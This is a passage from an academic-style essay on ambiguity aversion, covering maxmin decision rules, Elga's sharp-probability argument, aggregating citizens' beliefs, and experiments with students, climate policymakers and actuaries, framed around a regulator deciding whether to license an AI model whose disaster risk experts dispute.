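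People could also stick to their original plan. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have worked out how beliefs would have to change for this to make sense. In the urn example, once yellow is ruled out, the person has to stop considering urns with fewer than 15 black balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that nothing the person has learned counts against those urns, and that such a person takes account of sunk costs. Suppose a maxmin chooser can bet on red or on black, and can first pay for an extra $100 prize on yellow. If the extra prize costs $30, they buy it and plan to bet on black. If it costs $40, they decline it and plan to bet on red. Once they learn that the ball is not yellow, the choice between red and black is the same in both cases, but they bet differently because of a payment that no longer matters.

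Bradley and Steele prefer a rule that rejects an option only if another is better under every probability in the set. This rule sometimes allows people to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it, so the regulator may always run the honesty test. But the rule gives very little guidance. After the test, it would allow the regulator to permit, restrict or delay the model.

All these solutions give something up, and I think the critics are right that this weakens the case for maxmin where evidence keeps arriving, as it does for AI. But the honesty test is an extreme case, because most tests do not leave experts further apart whatever the result. A maxmin regulator would value a test that could bring the worried expert's estimate below 5 per cent.

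#### When someone else can change the odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why sensible people might make Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, people who offer you a bet often know more than you do or can influence the result. It is reasonable, for example, to distrust a used car with an unknown history, because the seller may be hiding something. People may bring the same habit into a laboratory, where nobody is trying to cheat them. On this view, ambiguity aversion is a mistake there but can be a sound strategy against an opponent.

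An AI company that applies for a licence is more like the car seller than the experimenter. It knows more about its model than the regulator does, and it can choose which tests to publish and when to apply. So even a strict Bayesian could raise the probability of disaster when the company provides little evidence. This would justify caution about what the company may be hiding, but not about questions nobody knows the answer to.

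### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, needs no new information to make trouble for people who use ranges. Take any uncertain claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose your probability for it is a range from 10 to 80 per cent. You know that someone will offer you these two bets, one straight after the other:

- **Bet A:** you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
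- **Bet B:** you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. People with a single probability for rain always accept at least one, because they accept A if rain is less than 60 per cent likely and B if it is more than 40 per cent likely. With your range, the worst expected value is −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B, so if you judge each bet separately by maxmin, you refuse both and turn down a certain $5.

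Elga considers several ways to avoid this and rejects them all. You could value every bet at the midpoint of your range, 45 per cent, but if your evidence is too vague for an exact probability, it seems odd that it should fix an exact price. You could narrow your range each time you act, but deciding to wear a raincoat is not evidence that it will rain. Or you could plan to accept B if you refuse A, but once A is gone, B offers the same money with the same chances as if A had never been offered, so it is unclear why the plan should matter. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities.

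Several philosophers disagree with Elga. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people who hold ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maxmin in particular. Maxmin need not lead anyone to refuse both bets. If you already hold A, refusing B leaves you with a worst expected value of −$5, while accepting it gives you $5 for certain, so you accept. You can foresee this when A is on offer, so you accept A as well. You have to look ahead and count the bets you already hold, but you don't need to change your beliefs or follow a plan you no longer like.

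This reply does not answer one of Elga's complaints. With your range, under maxmin you should pay at most $10 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, which is as exact as the midpoint rule's $45. But under maxmin you also should not sell that ticket for less than $80. The gap between the two prices reflects how little you know, and it would disappear if you used a single probability.

Public bodies may find it harder than individuals to look ahead in this way. A maxmin regulator accepts the AI model and the disaster insurance together but rejects either one alone. If separate agencies use maxmin to decide on the licence and the insurance, both will refuse. A government that wants to use maxmin should therefore apply it to the whole package.

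### Defending a choice and not being proved wrong

Much of this dispute comes from using "rational" for two standards, which Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) separate in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. A choice is objectively rational if you can convince any reasonable person that it is right, given your values. It is subjectively rational if nobody can convince you that it is wrong. They compare objective rationality to a criminal trial, in which the court acquits unless it can show that the accused is guilty. A civil court has no such obvious default and has to decide between the two sides even when the case is close.

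In their model, objective preferences follow a test close to Bewley's unanimity rule, and subjective choices follow maxmin with the same set of probabilities. Two axioms connect the two. Under the first, people choose in line with any preference they can defend objectively. Under the second, they take a certain option over an uncertain one unless they can show that the uncertain one is at least as good.

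If the experts' estimates run from 0.1 to 4.5 per cent, permitting the AI model and restricting it are both objectively better than delay, but neither is objectively better than the other. A maxmin regulator restricts, because the worst value is 7 billion for restricting and 5 billion for permitting. The regulator can prove to the company that delay would be wrong, but not that permitting would be. In defence of restricting, it can prove only that nobody can show it to be a mistake. With the original range, which goes up to 8 per cent, the regulator cannot prove that any option is better than another.

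The axiom that favours certainty is strong, and Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis shows how extreme maxmin is. They also mention a version in which the subjective choice uses a single probability from the set. Since 4.05 per cent lies between the two experts' estimates, a regulator who permits the model would also be subjectively rational under that version. I think both the regulator who delays and the one who permits can give a coherent account of their choice, and neither can show from the evidence alone that the other is wrong.

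### Choosing for other people

A person who pays extra for known odds spends their own money. When a regulator decides whether to delay a useful AI model because the odds are unknown, other people go without the model or bear its danger. The regulator therefore needs to know whose beliefs and whose dislike of ambiguity should count.

A public body could follow its citizens when they all agree, but they may agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose that a new AI system will move jobs between two regions. One region will gain 10 billion and the other will lose 20 billion, but nobody knows which. If each region is 90 per cent sure that it will be the winner, each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 billion, and both vote for the system. Yet the country is certain to lose 10 billion overall. Both regions support the system only because they disagree about which of them will gain, and at least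 one is badly wrong. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity and argued that governments need not respect it.

Ambiguity-averse citizens who agree about the facts can all prefer a policy that pays them less in total. For example, an urn holds 100 balls, of which between 30 and 70 are red and the rest black. Under one policy, a ball is drawn, and Ann gets $100 if it is red and Bob gets $100 if it is black. Under another, each gets $40 for certain. Both use maxmin and value their bets at $30, so both prefer the $40. But the bets always pay $100 in total and the certain payments only $80, so a government that cares about the total would choose the bets against both citizens' wishes. Neither citizen takes into account that one bet pays whenever the other doesn't.

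Thibault Gajdos, Jean-Marc Tallon and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud proved in 2008 that this conflict is general. A government that uses maxmin or a similar rule usually cannot respect every unanimous preference of maxmin citizens, even if the citizens all have the same set of probabilities. Whether this is a problem for the government or the citizens is debatable. In the example, the government could choose the bets and then have the winner share the money, so that Ann and Bob each get $50 for certain, which is better for both than $40. Without sharing, they could fairly complain that the government was making each of them face unknown odds for a total that only one of them will receive.

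Eric Danan and three colleagues, including Gajdos and Tallon, proposed in 2016 that governments should respect unanimity only when it is robust, meaning that each citizen prefers the policy under every probability he or she considers plausible. When citizens have different interests, this generally means the government may use only probabilities that everyone whose interests count finds plausible. If some citizens put the chance of disaster between 0.1 and 5 per cent and others between 4 and 8 per cent, the government could use the range from 4 to 5 per cent. A maxmin regulator would then restrict the model, because restricting is worth at least 5 billion and permitting may be worth nothing.

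This solution fails when the ranges do not overlap, as when one group is certain of 0.1 per cent and another of 8 per cent. Danan and colleagues offer a weaker principle for such cases, which respects unanimity only about outcomes that all citizens value in the same way. It lets the government use any probability between the citizens' estimates, so it always applies but rules out much less. The robust principle also gives great power to people with narrow ranges. If one group insisted on exactly 4 per cent, the government would have to use 4 per cent, however unsure everyone else was.

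#### The duty to give reasons

Officials also have to explain their decisions. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler imagine a health official deciding whether to give newborn babies a new vaccine. The vaccine will prevent deaths from a virus but may cause some too, and nobody knows the probabilities. Some children will probably die whatever the official decides, and their parents may go to court. An official who had picked a probability arbitrarily would find it hard to justify the decision to them.

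This is a good reason for officials to use a range when the evidence supports nothing more exact, but it isn't a reason to focus on the worst case. Parents whose child died of the virus could ask why the official gave so much weight to the most pessimistic estimate of the vaccine's dangers. In the licensing example, patients who would have benefited from the AI model could ask the same about the 8 per cent.

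A duty to give reasons probably supports openness more than it supports any particular decision rule. The regulator can publish its range of probabilities, say which options are worse than another under every probability in that range, and admit that its choice among the rest depends on how cautious it wants to be. Gilboa and colleagues suggest one reason for caution in that choice. Their imaginary adviser warns a decision-maker that liking uncertainty is fine for a gambler but "doesn't look very good for a public figure". This advice is about reputation, however, and an official who follows it may delay useful models mainly to avoid blame.

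#### Many small decisions and one large one

Governments make thousands of decisions, which seems to favour choosing the option with the highest expected value each time. Some decisions may turn out badly, but the government should do well in the long run, as Knight's champagne makers do despite their burst bottles.

This works for ambiguity only if the disputes are unrelated. Suppose the regulator licenses 1,000 small AI products instead of one large model, each with a thousandth of the benefits and harms. If the products are all different and the worried expert is right about half of them, permitting them all brings in about 9.5 billion, while delaying them brings in nothing. An agency that was very ambiguity-averse about each product would delay them all and lose that money for no good reason.

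If the products are all based on the same model, the worried expert is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them. Assuming they fail independently, the total will be close to 49 billion if the optimistic expert is right and close to −30 billion if the worried one is. Licensing many products therefore removes most of the uncertainty due to chance, but the total still depends on which expert is right. The regulator could at least find that out quickly, since the worried expert expects eight failures in the first 100 products and the optimist expects almost none.

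A single decision that could end in catastrophe has neither advantage. One disaster costs 950 billion, as much as 19 successful releases bring in, and a disaster that killed most of humanity would leave few people to benefit from the long-run average. A Bayesian can still recommend using 4.05 per cent for such a decision, because Savage's axioms apply to one choice as much as to many. But consistency is then the only argument for that number, and the regulator has to decide whether it is enough when there are no good grounds for trusting the two experts equally.

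## Laboratory experiments with the general public and students

A regulator has to know how common ambiguity aversion is among the people it serves, whether or not that aversion is rational. Since 1961, researchers have run hundreds of versions of Ellsberg's urn bets, mostly with students. They find more or less ambiguity aversion depending on whether people stand to win or lose, how likely the event is, and even how the experimenter pays them.

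### Gains, losses and unlikely events

In Ellsberg's bets, people had a moderate chance of winning a prize. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Ambiguity attitudes*, reviewed experiments that also covered losses and unlikely events. People tend to avoid ambiguity when they have a moderate chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss, and to seek it when they have a small chance of a gain or a moderate chance of a loss. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the same fourfold pattern with bets on stock indices instead of urns.

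An AI disaster with a disputed chance of 0.1 to 8 per cent is an unlikely loss, so people's attitudes to ambiguity about unlikely losses matter most here. If people sought such ambiguity, expert disagreement would make them more willing to accept a dangerous model.

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested all four combinations in the same way. Each person chose between a bag of 100 chips with a known mix of colours and a bag with an unknown mix, and won or lost €20 if a particular colour was drawn. Losses were taken from €20 that everyone received at the start. The researchers then varied the known odds to find where each person switched bags. Between 63 and 78 per cent switched so close to equal odds that they could have been neutral towards ambiguity.

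| Bet | Usual pattern | Chose unknown odds, everyone | Chose unknown odds, without near-neutral people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance of winning €20 | Aversion | 39% | 15% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | Seeking | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | Seeking | 58% | 71% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | Aversion | 63% | 28% |

The last row is hard to interpret because most people preferred unknown odds for the unlikely loss, and the usual aversion appears only among the 25 who were not near neutral. The other 48 can't all have been indifferent, because about four in five of them had picked the bag with unknown odds. The version of the study published in 2018 has a milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, which fits these results better.

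A much larger study provides stronger evidence of ambiguity aversion for unlikely losses. L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, asked 2,939 students in 30 countries what certain sum of money they considered equal in value to a bet on a numbered ball. The ball came either from an urn holding the numbers 1 to 8 or from one where some numbers might be missing and others repeated. To avoid the second urn, students gave up the equivalent of about 8 percentage points of the chance of winning, but accepted only about 3 extra points of the chance of losing. For losses, the aversion was strong when the chance of losing was 12.5 per cent, the smallest tested, and absent when it was 87.5 per cent, the largest.

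An AI licence combines an unlikely loss with a likely gain. The closest bet that Kocher and colleagues tested had a 90 per cent chance of winning €10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing €10. In the first choice, 58 per cent of participants chose the unknown odds, but the second stage showed slight ambiguity aversion, so it is unclear whether people prefer or avoid unknown odds in such a bet.

### Insensitivity to likelihood

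The fourfold pattern may arise because people react too little to differences in likelihood when they don't know the odds. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, measured this in six surveys of 2,177 Dutch adults. People chose between winning €20 if the Amsterdam stock index did something, such as rise over the next six months, and winning €20 with a known chance on a wheel of fortune. The aim was to find the known chance, m, that each person considered as good as the bet on the index. For someone with the median attitudes, the estimates imply roughly:

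m = 0.27 + 0.4P

Here P is how likely the person thinks the event is. Someone who thinks it has a 25 per cent chance treats a bet on it like one with a known 37 per cent chance. They treat a believed chance of 50 per cent as 47 per cent, and 75 per cent as 57 per cent. This person therefore seeks ambiguity when a gain is unlikely and avoids it when a gain is likely. The drop from 50 to 47 reflects their general ambiguity aversion.

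If people treat losses the same way, an unlikely loss will worry them more than their own beliefs justify, and they will respond too weakly to good news. With a slope of 0.4, a fall of 7 percentage points in the believed chance of disaster would count as a fall of less than 3. The formula would turn a 4 per cent chance into 29 per cent, but the stock market events in the survey were all much more likely than 4 per cent, so it should not be applied directly to AI disasters. But l'Haridon and colleagues also found insensitivity in nearly all the countries they studied, for both gains and losses.

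### Differences between people and countries

On average, students in each of the 30 countries were averse to ambiguity about gains. For losses, students in most countries were averse to ambiguity, those in Nigeria sought it, and the results for Peru, Tunisia and the United Kingdom were consistent with neutrality. Students in richer countries were more averse to ambiguous gains. National characteristics such as income explained 85 per cent of the differences between countries for gains, but a close fit is easy to get with about a dozen characteristics and only 30 countries. Differences between countries also made up less than 1 per cent of all the variation in answers.

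Individuals varied much more, and sex, age, studies and cultural attitudes explained only about 3 per cent of that variation in l'Haridon and colleagues' data. Much of the rest was probably noise. When students valued two almost identical bets with a 12.5 per cent chance of the larger prize, the correlation between their ambiguity premiums was only 0.24. In each survey of the Dutch adults, 55 per cent made the error, at least once, of valuing a bet on a narrow event, such as a large rise in the index, above a bet on a broader event that included it.

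Ambiguity aversion does seem to be a stable attitude, though measurements of it are noisy. In the Dutch data, the raw correlation between people's ambiguity aversion in earlier and later surveys was 0.25. After a correction for measurement error, the earlier surveys predicted the later ones almost one for one, and aversion about the stock market likewise predicted aversion about winter temperatures. The correction assumes that a person's errors in different surveys are unrelated. Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments*, also found that investors' ambiguity aversion was highly correlated across assets.

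Von Gaudecker and colleagues sorted people into four types. About 30 per cent were nearly ambiguity-neutral, 27 per cent were ambiguity-averse, 23 per cent were ambiguity-seeking, and 20 per cent chose too erratically to show a clear attitude. A government that wanted to adopt the public's attitude to ambiguity would therefore have to choose among several.

### Payment by one random choice

Some experiments may have missed ambiguity aversion because of how researchers paid participants. Researchers often ask for several choices and then pay for only one, drawn at random, so that people take every choice seriously. But the draw can work like Raiffa's coin, letting people hedge the ambiguity in one choice with another.

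Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested this with two bags of two chips. One held a red chip and a blue chip, and the other held an unknown mix of the two colours. A winning colour paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one, so choosing the known bag meant accepting a slightly smaller prize. In one group, people picked a colour and made a single choice of bag, and 50 per cent chose the known bag. In other groups, people chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a die decided which choice counted. Only 25 to 29 per cent of them chose the known bag both times.

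Someone who picks the unknown bag twice gets an even chance of winning from the die, plus the extra 20 cents. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse people treated their choices as one problem and hedged this way, while the other half considered each choice separately.

Random choices would also have produced 50 and 25 per cent, but they would have been spread about equally across all four combinations of bags, and the participants' choices were not. In a follow-up with 215 people, which the pandemic cut short, random payment had a smaller effect, lowering the share choosing the known bag by 11 percentage points (p = 0.093). This suggests that only about a quarter of ambiguity-averse people hedged.

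Kocher and colleagues also used random payment, so their figures may be too low. Von Gaudecker and colleagues had the computer select which question would be paid before people chose, partly to discourage hedging, and they report little sign of hedging. But in Baillon and colleagues' experiment, ambiguity aversion was still absent when the draw was made first.

### Possible causes

Some people may simply have trouble with compound risk. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an urn holds ten red balls or ten black ones. The chance of drawing red is one half, but finding it means combining two stages. In 2007, Yoram Halevy compared such bets with bets on an urn whose mix of colors was unknown. As Chen explains in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, people who were neutral to ambiguity could combine the stages, while people who were not neutral almost always failed to. Compound risk also lowered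 what people would pay for a bet by about as much as ambiguity did.

If ambiguity aversion is only a failure to combine probabilities, the regulator could remove it by writing down the average of its two experts' estimates, 4.05 per cent. But a general dislike of complicated bets could cause both the aversion and the failure to combine probabilities. In Kuzmics and colleagues' experiment, explaining the problem to people did not remove the aversion.

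#### Suspicion

Chen tested a version of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's idea that people bring a distrust of better-informed opponents into the laboratory. To remove the experimenter's advantage, Chen let participants create the uncertainty themselves. Each person sent one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to everyone else. They could then bet on a fair coin or on the symbol most of the others had sent. The 418 participants in Zurich received no reward for their choice of bet. In 14 of 16 sessions, they preferred the symbols to the coin.

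In a second version, people could win €4 by betting on a coin or on a draw from a virtual urn filled with the arrows the others had sent. In one session of 30 people, 63 per cent chose the urn. This reverses the usual result, but Chen's design also gave people a reason to expect better odds from the urn. In that session, 60 per cent had sent the same arrow, so anyone who correctly guessed which arrow was more popular had a better chance with the urn than with the coin. Chen accepts that the hope of better odds may have outweighed a small amount of ambiguity aversion.

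Other experiments have removed the experimenter's advantage, with mixed results. Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets filled an urn using balls that bounced unpredictably down a board of nails, and most people still avoided it. Kocher and colleagues had people pick their colour before they knew anything about the bets, so that nobody could rig the bag against them, but the researchers still found aversion for the 50 per cent chance of a gain. Suspicion therefore probably explains only part of the aversion.

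#### Comparison with something better known

Craig Fox and Amos Tversky argued in 1995 that ambiguity bothers people mainly when they compare an ambiguous situation with one they know more about, an effect they called comparative ignorance. In one of their studies, people bet on the future temperature in a familiar city and in an unfamiliar city with a similar climate. Later studies also found that ambiguity aversion is strongest when people see known and unknown odds side by side.

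Ambiguity aversion may not require a comparison, however. L'Haridon and colleagues asked about known and unknown odds in separate parts of their experiment and still found aversion for gains in every country, though the students had seen the known odds first. If Fox and Tversky are right, a regulator may be stricter with a new AI model when reviewing it alongside a familiar product than when reviewing it alone.

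#### Fear of being judged

Losing a bet with unknown odds can look foolish. Shawn Curley, Frank Yates and Richard Abrams found in 1986 that people avoided ambiguity more when others would see the result. Stefan Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker later used two DVDs as prizes and let people keep secret which one they preferred, so nobody else could tell whether they had won the one they wanted. Ambiguity aversion largely disappeared.

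Officials usually make their decisions in public, so they may be more ambiguity-averse at work than in an anonymous laboratory.

### Groups and choices for others

There is less evidence about people who decide together. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, studied how attitudes change when people talk to one another. Discussion alone had no effect. When people had a financial reason to persuade their partners, those who were neutral to ambiguity tended to succeed. A committee might therefore be less ambiguity-averse than its members if they have a reason to reach agreement and not just to state their views.

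People may also be less averse to ambiguity when the stakes are not their own. Chen cites a 2018 study by Zhihua Li and colleagues that found no ambiguity aversion in decisions about a charitable project in rural India. A single project is limited evidence, and those decisions were about helping people, whereas an AI regulator also has to decide how much danger to impose on them.

### Conflicting studies of a hazard

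The experiment most like the regulator's problem used pollution risks instead of urns. In *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) asked 646 people at a shopping mall in North Carolina to imagine moving to one of two areas where pollution caused disease. For one area, two studies gave different rates of nerve disease, which always averaged 175 cases per million. For the other, the rate was known, and a computer adjusted it until the person found both areas equally good.

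| Studies, in the order shown | Average answer, no dates given | Average answer, second study described as later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150, then 200 | 178 | 182 |
| 200, then 150 | 178 | 174 |
| 110, then 240 | 191 | 197 |
| 240, then 110 | 170 | 159 |

The median answer was close to 175, as expected utility with equal trust in the studies would suggest. But some people ignored one study completely. When 240 came last and had no date, 13 of 58 people answered 240, compared with only 1 of 29 when it came first. Most people who answered 240 were therefore apparently following the last study they read, rather than the worst one, as they would under maxmin. It can be sensible to give more weight to a more recent study, which may use better methods, but the order of studies on a screen is not evidence of their quality.

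The worst case did matter in another part of the survey. Two sets of lymph cancer studies both averaged 130 cases per million, but one ranged from 105 to 135 and the other from 125 to 155. The average answer was significantly higher for the second set.

An agency that publishes two estimates of an AI danger could therefore alarm or reassure people by changing their order. The experts' tone may matter too. *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (2012) reports that people give extra weight to advisers who express certainty, which would favour the most confident AI experts, who may not be the best informed.

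### From urn bets to AI rules

Attitudes measured with small bets are somewhat related to larger decisions. In the Dutch survey, ambiguity-averse people were 8 percentage points less likely to own risky investments than nearly ambiguity-neutral people with similar wealth, education and risk aversion. But l'Haridon and colleagues mention a large field experiment in India in which ambiguity aversion did not predict who bought insurance, and Trautmann and van de Kuilen describe the evidence on behaviour outside the laboratory as mixed.

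The bets also differ from AI licensing in ways that affect the main question. The unlikely losses in the paid experiments had chances of 10 or 12.5 per cent, far above the optimistic expert's 0.1 per cent. Viscusi and colleagues asked about much rarer harms, but their participants made only hypothetical choices about where to live. People betting on an urn know all the possible colours in advance and usually cannot wait for more evidence.

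The experiments are more useful for designing a regulator's procedures than for deciding whether it should share the public's ambiguity aversion. Even a perfect measurement of that aversion would not settle the question, because some of it comes from errors or fear of embarrassment and some from reasonable distrust of a better-informed opponent. A regulator could work out the combined probabilities explicitly, vary the order in which its members read conflicting evidence, and ask for their first judgements in private. These steps would not settle which expert is right, but they would make the decision depend less on how the disagreement is presented.

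## Experiments with policymakers, judges and risk professionals

Students are easy to recruit for experiments, but officials would decide whether to license AI models. Officials are older than students and more used to experts disagreeing, and insurance professionals estimate uncertain losses for a living. If ambiguity aversion came from inexperience or poor arithmetic, both groups should show less of it than students do.

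### Climate policymakers in Paris

In December 2015, Berger and Bosetti interviewed 80 people from 49 countries at the UN climate conference in Paris. They used the word "policymaker" broadly. Forty-three were negotiators for their governments, including three heads of delegation. The others included 19 representatives of non-governmental organisations, ten researchers and four people from the private sector.

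The respondents were volunteers, and each interview took about 15 minutes. They compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with three other urns, one at a time. Respondents picked a colour to bet on in each urn and then chose which urn to draw from, or said they didn't mind. A correct bet was worth €50, but the researchers paid only one respondent in 50, so the average value of a bet with even odds was 50 cents.

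| Other urn | What respondents knew about it | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Didn't mind | Preferred the other urn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin | A coin toss decides whether all 100 balls are red or all are black | 24 | 41 | 15 |
| Experts | One expert says all the balls are red, the other says all are black | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| Unknown mix | There are 100 balls, each red or black | 46 | 22 | 12 |

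In Ellsberg's two-urn bet, shown in the last row, 57.5 per cent of the 80 policymakers were ambiguity-averse, 27.5 per cent were neutral and 15 per cent were ambiguity-seeking. Even if the 80 had been a random sample, the share of all policymakers who are averse could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 68 per cent. It is much clearer that aversion is more common than seeking, since 46 of the 58 people with a preference chose the known odds.

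Berger and Bosetti gave the same choices to 189 students at Bocconi University in Milan, and 70.4 per cent of them were ambiguity-averse. Policymakers may therefore dislike ambiguity somewhat less than students, but the payments also differed. Every student received money for one choice, with a prize of €15, whereas most policymakers knew they would probably receive nothing.

The expert urn is closest to the regulator's problem. Respondents were told that both experts were the best available and had excellent track records, and 41 of the 80 still preferred the known odds. Anyone who trusted one expert more could have bet on that expert's colour and expected to win more than half the time. Berger and Bosetti therefore think their experiment may understate the dislike of expert conflict. But nobody had to choose between the expert urn and the unknown mix, so the results don't show whether policymakers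 find conflict worse than ignorance. They also don't show how strong anyone's dislike was, because a slight preference for the known urn counted as much as a strong one.

### Preference or miscalculation

The coin urn tested whether people avoid ambiguity only because they struggle with compound risk, as Halevy's results had suggested. It gives the same one-half chance of winning as the 50–50 urn, so someone who can combine its two stages and cares only about the overall chance should be indifferent between the two urns.

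Of the 58 policymakers who were not neutral to ambiguity, 24 passed this test and 34 failed it. Miscalculation can't easily explain the choices of the 24 who passed, but they are a minority, and people who failed were significantly less likely to be neutral (p = 0.006). On these numbers alone, Berger and Bosetti's conclusion that ambiguity aversion is a genuine preference looks doubtful.

The evidence is stronger if we separate people who avoid ambiguity from people who seek it:

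| Group | Averse | Neutral | Seeking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policymakers who passed the coin test (41) | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Policymakers who failed (39) | 62% | 13% | 26% |
| Students who passed (134) | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| Students who failed (55) | 73% | 13% | 15% |

Ambiguity aversion was almost as common among people who combined probabilities correctly as among those who did not, which suggests that it is not only a failure to combine probabilities. People who combined them incorrectly were less often ambiguity-neutral, mainly because more of them were ambiguity-seeking.

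The results for the negotiators are less clear. Only 15 of the 43 passed the coin test, and 7 of those 15 were not neutral to ambiguity, compared with 23 of the 28 who failed. So most of the negotiators who were not neutral (23 of 30) also mishandled a simple compound risk. Of the 37 other delegates, 26 passed, including 17 of the 28 who were not neutral. The difference in pass rates between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), though the groups were about equally likely to be neutral to ambiguity.

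Berger and Bosetti link the negotiators' low pass rate to their country of origin and skill with numbers. About 74 per cent of respondents from OECD countries, which are mostly rich, passed the test, compared with 28 per cent of the rest. Of those who had used climate forecasts more accurately earlier in the interview, 67 per cent passed, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Neither characteristic had a detectable effect on whether people were neutral to ambiguity, which again suggests that poor arithmetic is not the main cause of people not being neutral.

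They also found that attitudes to the expert urn predicted ambiguity neutrality much better than attitudes to the coin urn did. This result is less informative than it seems, because the expert urn is ambiguous too, and people who dislike one bet with unknown odds can be expected to dislike another.

Passing the coin test rules out one kind of mistake, but ambiguity aversion could still be a poor guide to policy for other reasons. The policymakers made their choices face to face with an interviewer, and earlier experiments found that people avoid ambiguity more when others are watching. Some policymakers may therefore have avoided ambiguity to look prudent.

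### Actuaries at a conference

Actuaries calculate risks for insurers, so their choices are less likely to reflect bad arithmetic. In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti compared 84 people at an international congress of actuaries in Berlin in 2018 with 125 social science students at Bocconi. The actuaries had an average of 13 years of relevant experience, and 90 per cent had at least a master's degree.

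Everyone bet on the colour of a card, with a prize of €200 for actuaries and €20 for students. The researchers paid one actuary in ten, and every student for one choice. Instead of choosing between two decks, participants chose between each bet and a list of certain amounts, which revealed how much the bet was worth to them. The researchers could then calculate a premium for avoiding each deck:

premium = (value of the 50–50 bet − value of the other bet) / the larger of the two values

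Someone who valued the 50–50 bet at €90 and a bet on an unknown deck at €72 would have a premium of 18/90, or 20 per cent. The average premiums were:

| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even chance of all red or all black | −0.7% | 1.0% |
| Even chance of 25% red or 75% red | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| Unknown chance of all red or all black | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| Unknown chance of 25% red or 75% red | 10.6% | 18.1% |
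| Unknown mix of red and black | 19.0% | 19.1% |

Students paid a lot to avoid the more complicated compound risk in the second row, while actuaries paid almost nothing. Yet the two groups paid nearly identical premiums to avoid the unknown mix. Students who disliked the complicated compound risk also tended to dislike the unknown mix (correlation 0.48), but among actuaries the correlation was 0.11 and not statistically significant. *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else*, Bosetti's summary for general readers, concludes from this that ambiguity aversion "resembles a preference".

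This is better evidence against the miscalculation theory than the Paris interviews, because most of the actuaries plainly could do the calculations. A premium of 19 per cent is also fairly mild. A maxmin chooser who thought the deck might contain no cards of the winning colour would value the bet at nothing, a premium of 100 per cent. A maxmin chooser who cared only about average winnings would show a premium of 19 per cent if they thought the deck held between about 40 and 60 red cards in 100.

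However, the two groups seem to have behaved differently despite their equal averages. The counts that Aydogan and colleagues give imply that about 39 of the 74 actuaries with fully consistent answers were neutral towards all three ambiguous decks, compared with only about one in seven students. For the averages to match, the remaining actuaries must have averaged a premium of roughly 40 per cent for the unknown mix, compared with about 22 per cent for the remaining students. A government that replaced a regulator who behaved like the students with an actuary might therefore get someone who ignores ambiguity or someone who dislikes it strongly.

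It is unclear whether training causes this difference, because the actuaries were also about 20 years older than the students, richer and more likely to have studied mathematics or science. Like the Paris interviews, the experiment used only gains with a roughly even chance, where people tend to be most averse to ambiguity.

### Actuaries pricing a rare failure

An earlier survey, reported in Hogarth and Kunreuther's *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), covered much less likely losses and drew usable replies from 469 actuaries in North America. Each had to imagine advising a computer manufacturer on the price of a one-year warranty. If a certain component failed, the repair would cost $100, and the probability of failure was 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the survey.

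In some versions, experts had tested the component and agreed on the probability. In others, the test results had confused the experts, who disagreed considerably. Actuaries in this second group were given the same probability as a "best estimate" but told not to be at all confident in it. The versions also differed in whether computers failed independently or shared a manufacturing fault, so that if one failed, they all would.

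To compare prices at different probabilities, Hogarth and Kunreuther divided the expected loss by the price. The average ratios correspond to these prices for each dollar of expected loss:

| Type of failure | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | $1.18 | $1.79 |
| Shared fault | $1.67 | $2.78 |

Expected utility can explain part of this pattern. Suppose the manufacturer sells two computers that fail independently. If everyone agrees that each has a 20 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Now suppose one expert says 10 per cent and another says 30. The chance that both fail is 1 per cent if the first is right and 9 per cent if the second is right, which averages to 5 per cent. Disagreement makes a large combined loss more likely even though each computer's average chance of failing is still 20 per cent, so a risk-averse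 insurer has a good reason to charge more.

This reason no longer applies when the computers share a fault, because they then either all fail or all work. The chance that they all fail is 20 per cent whether or not the experts agree, so someone who follows expected utility and accepts the best estimate should charge the same price in both cases. The actuaries charged about two-thirds more when the experts disagreed. Six actuaries refused to insure the component, and five of them faced both a shared fault and disagreement.

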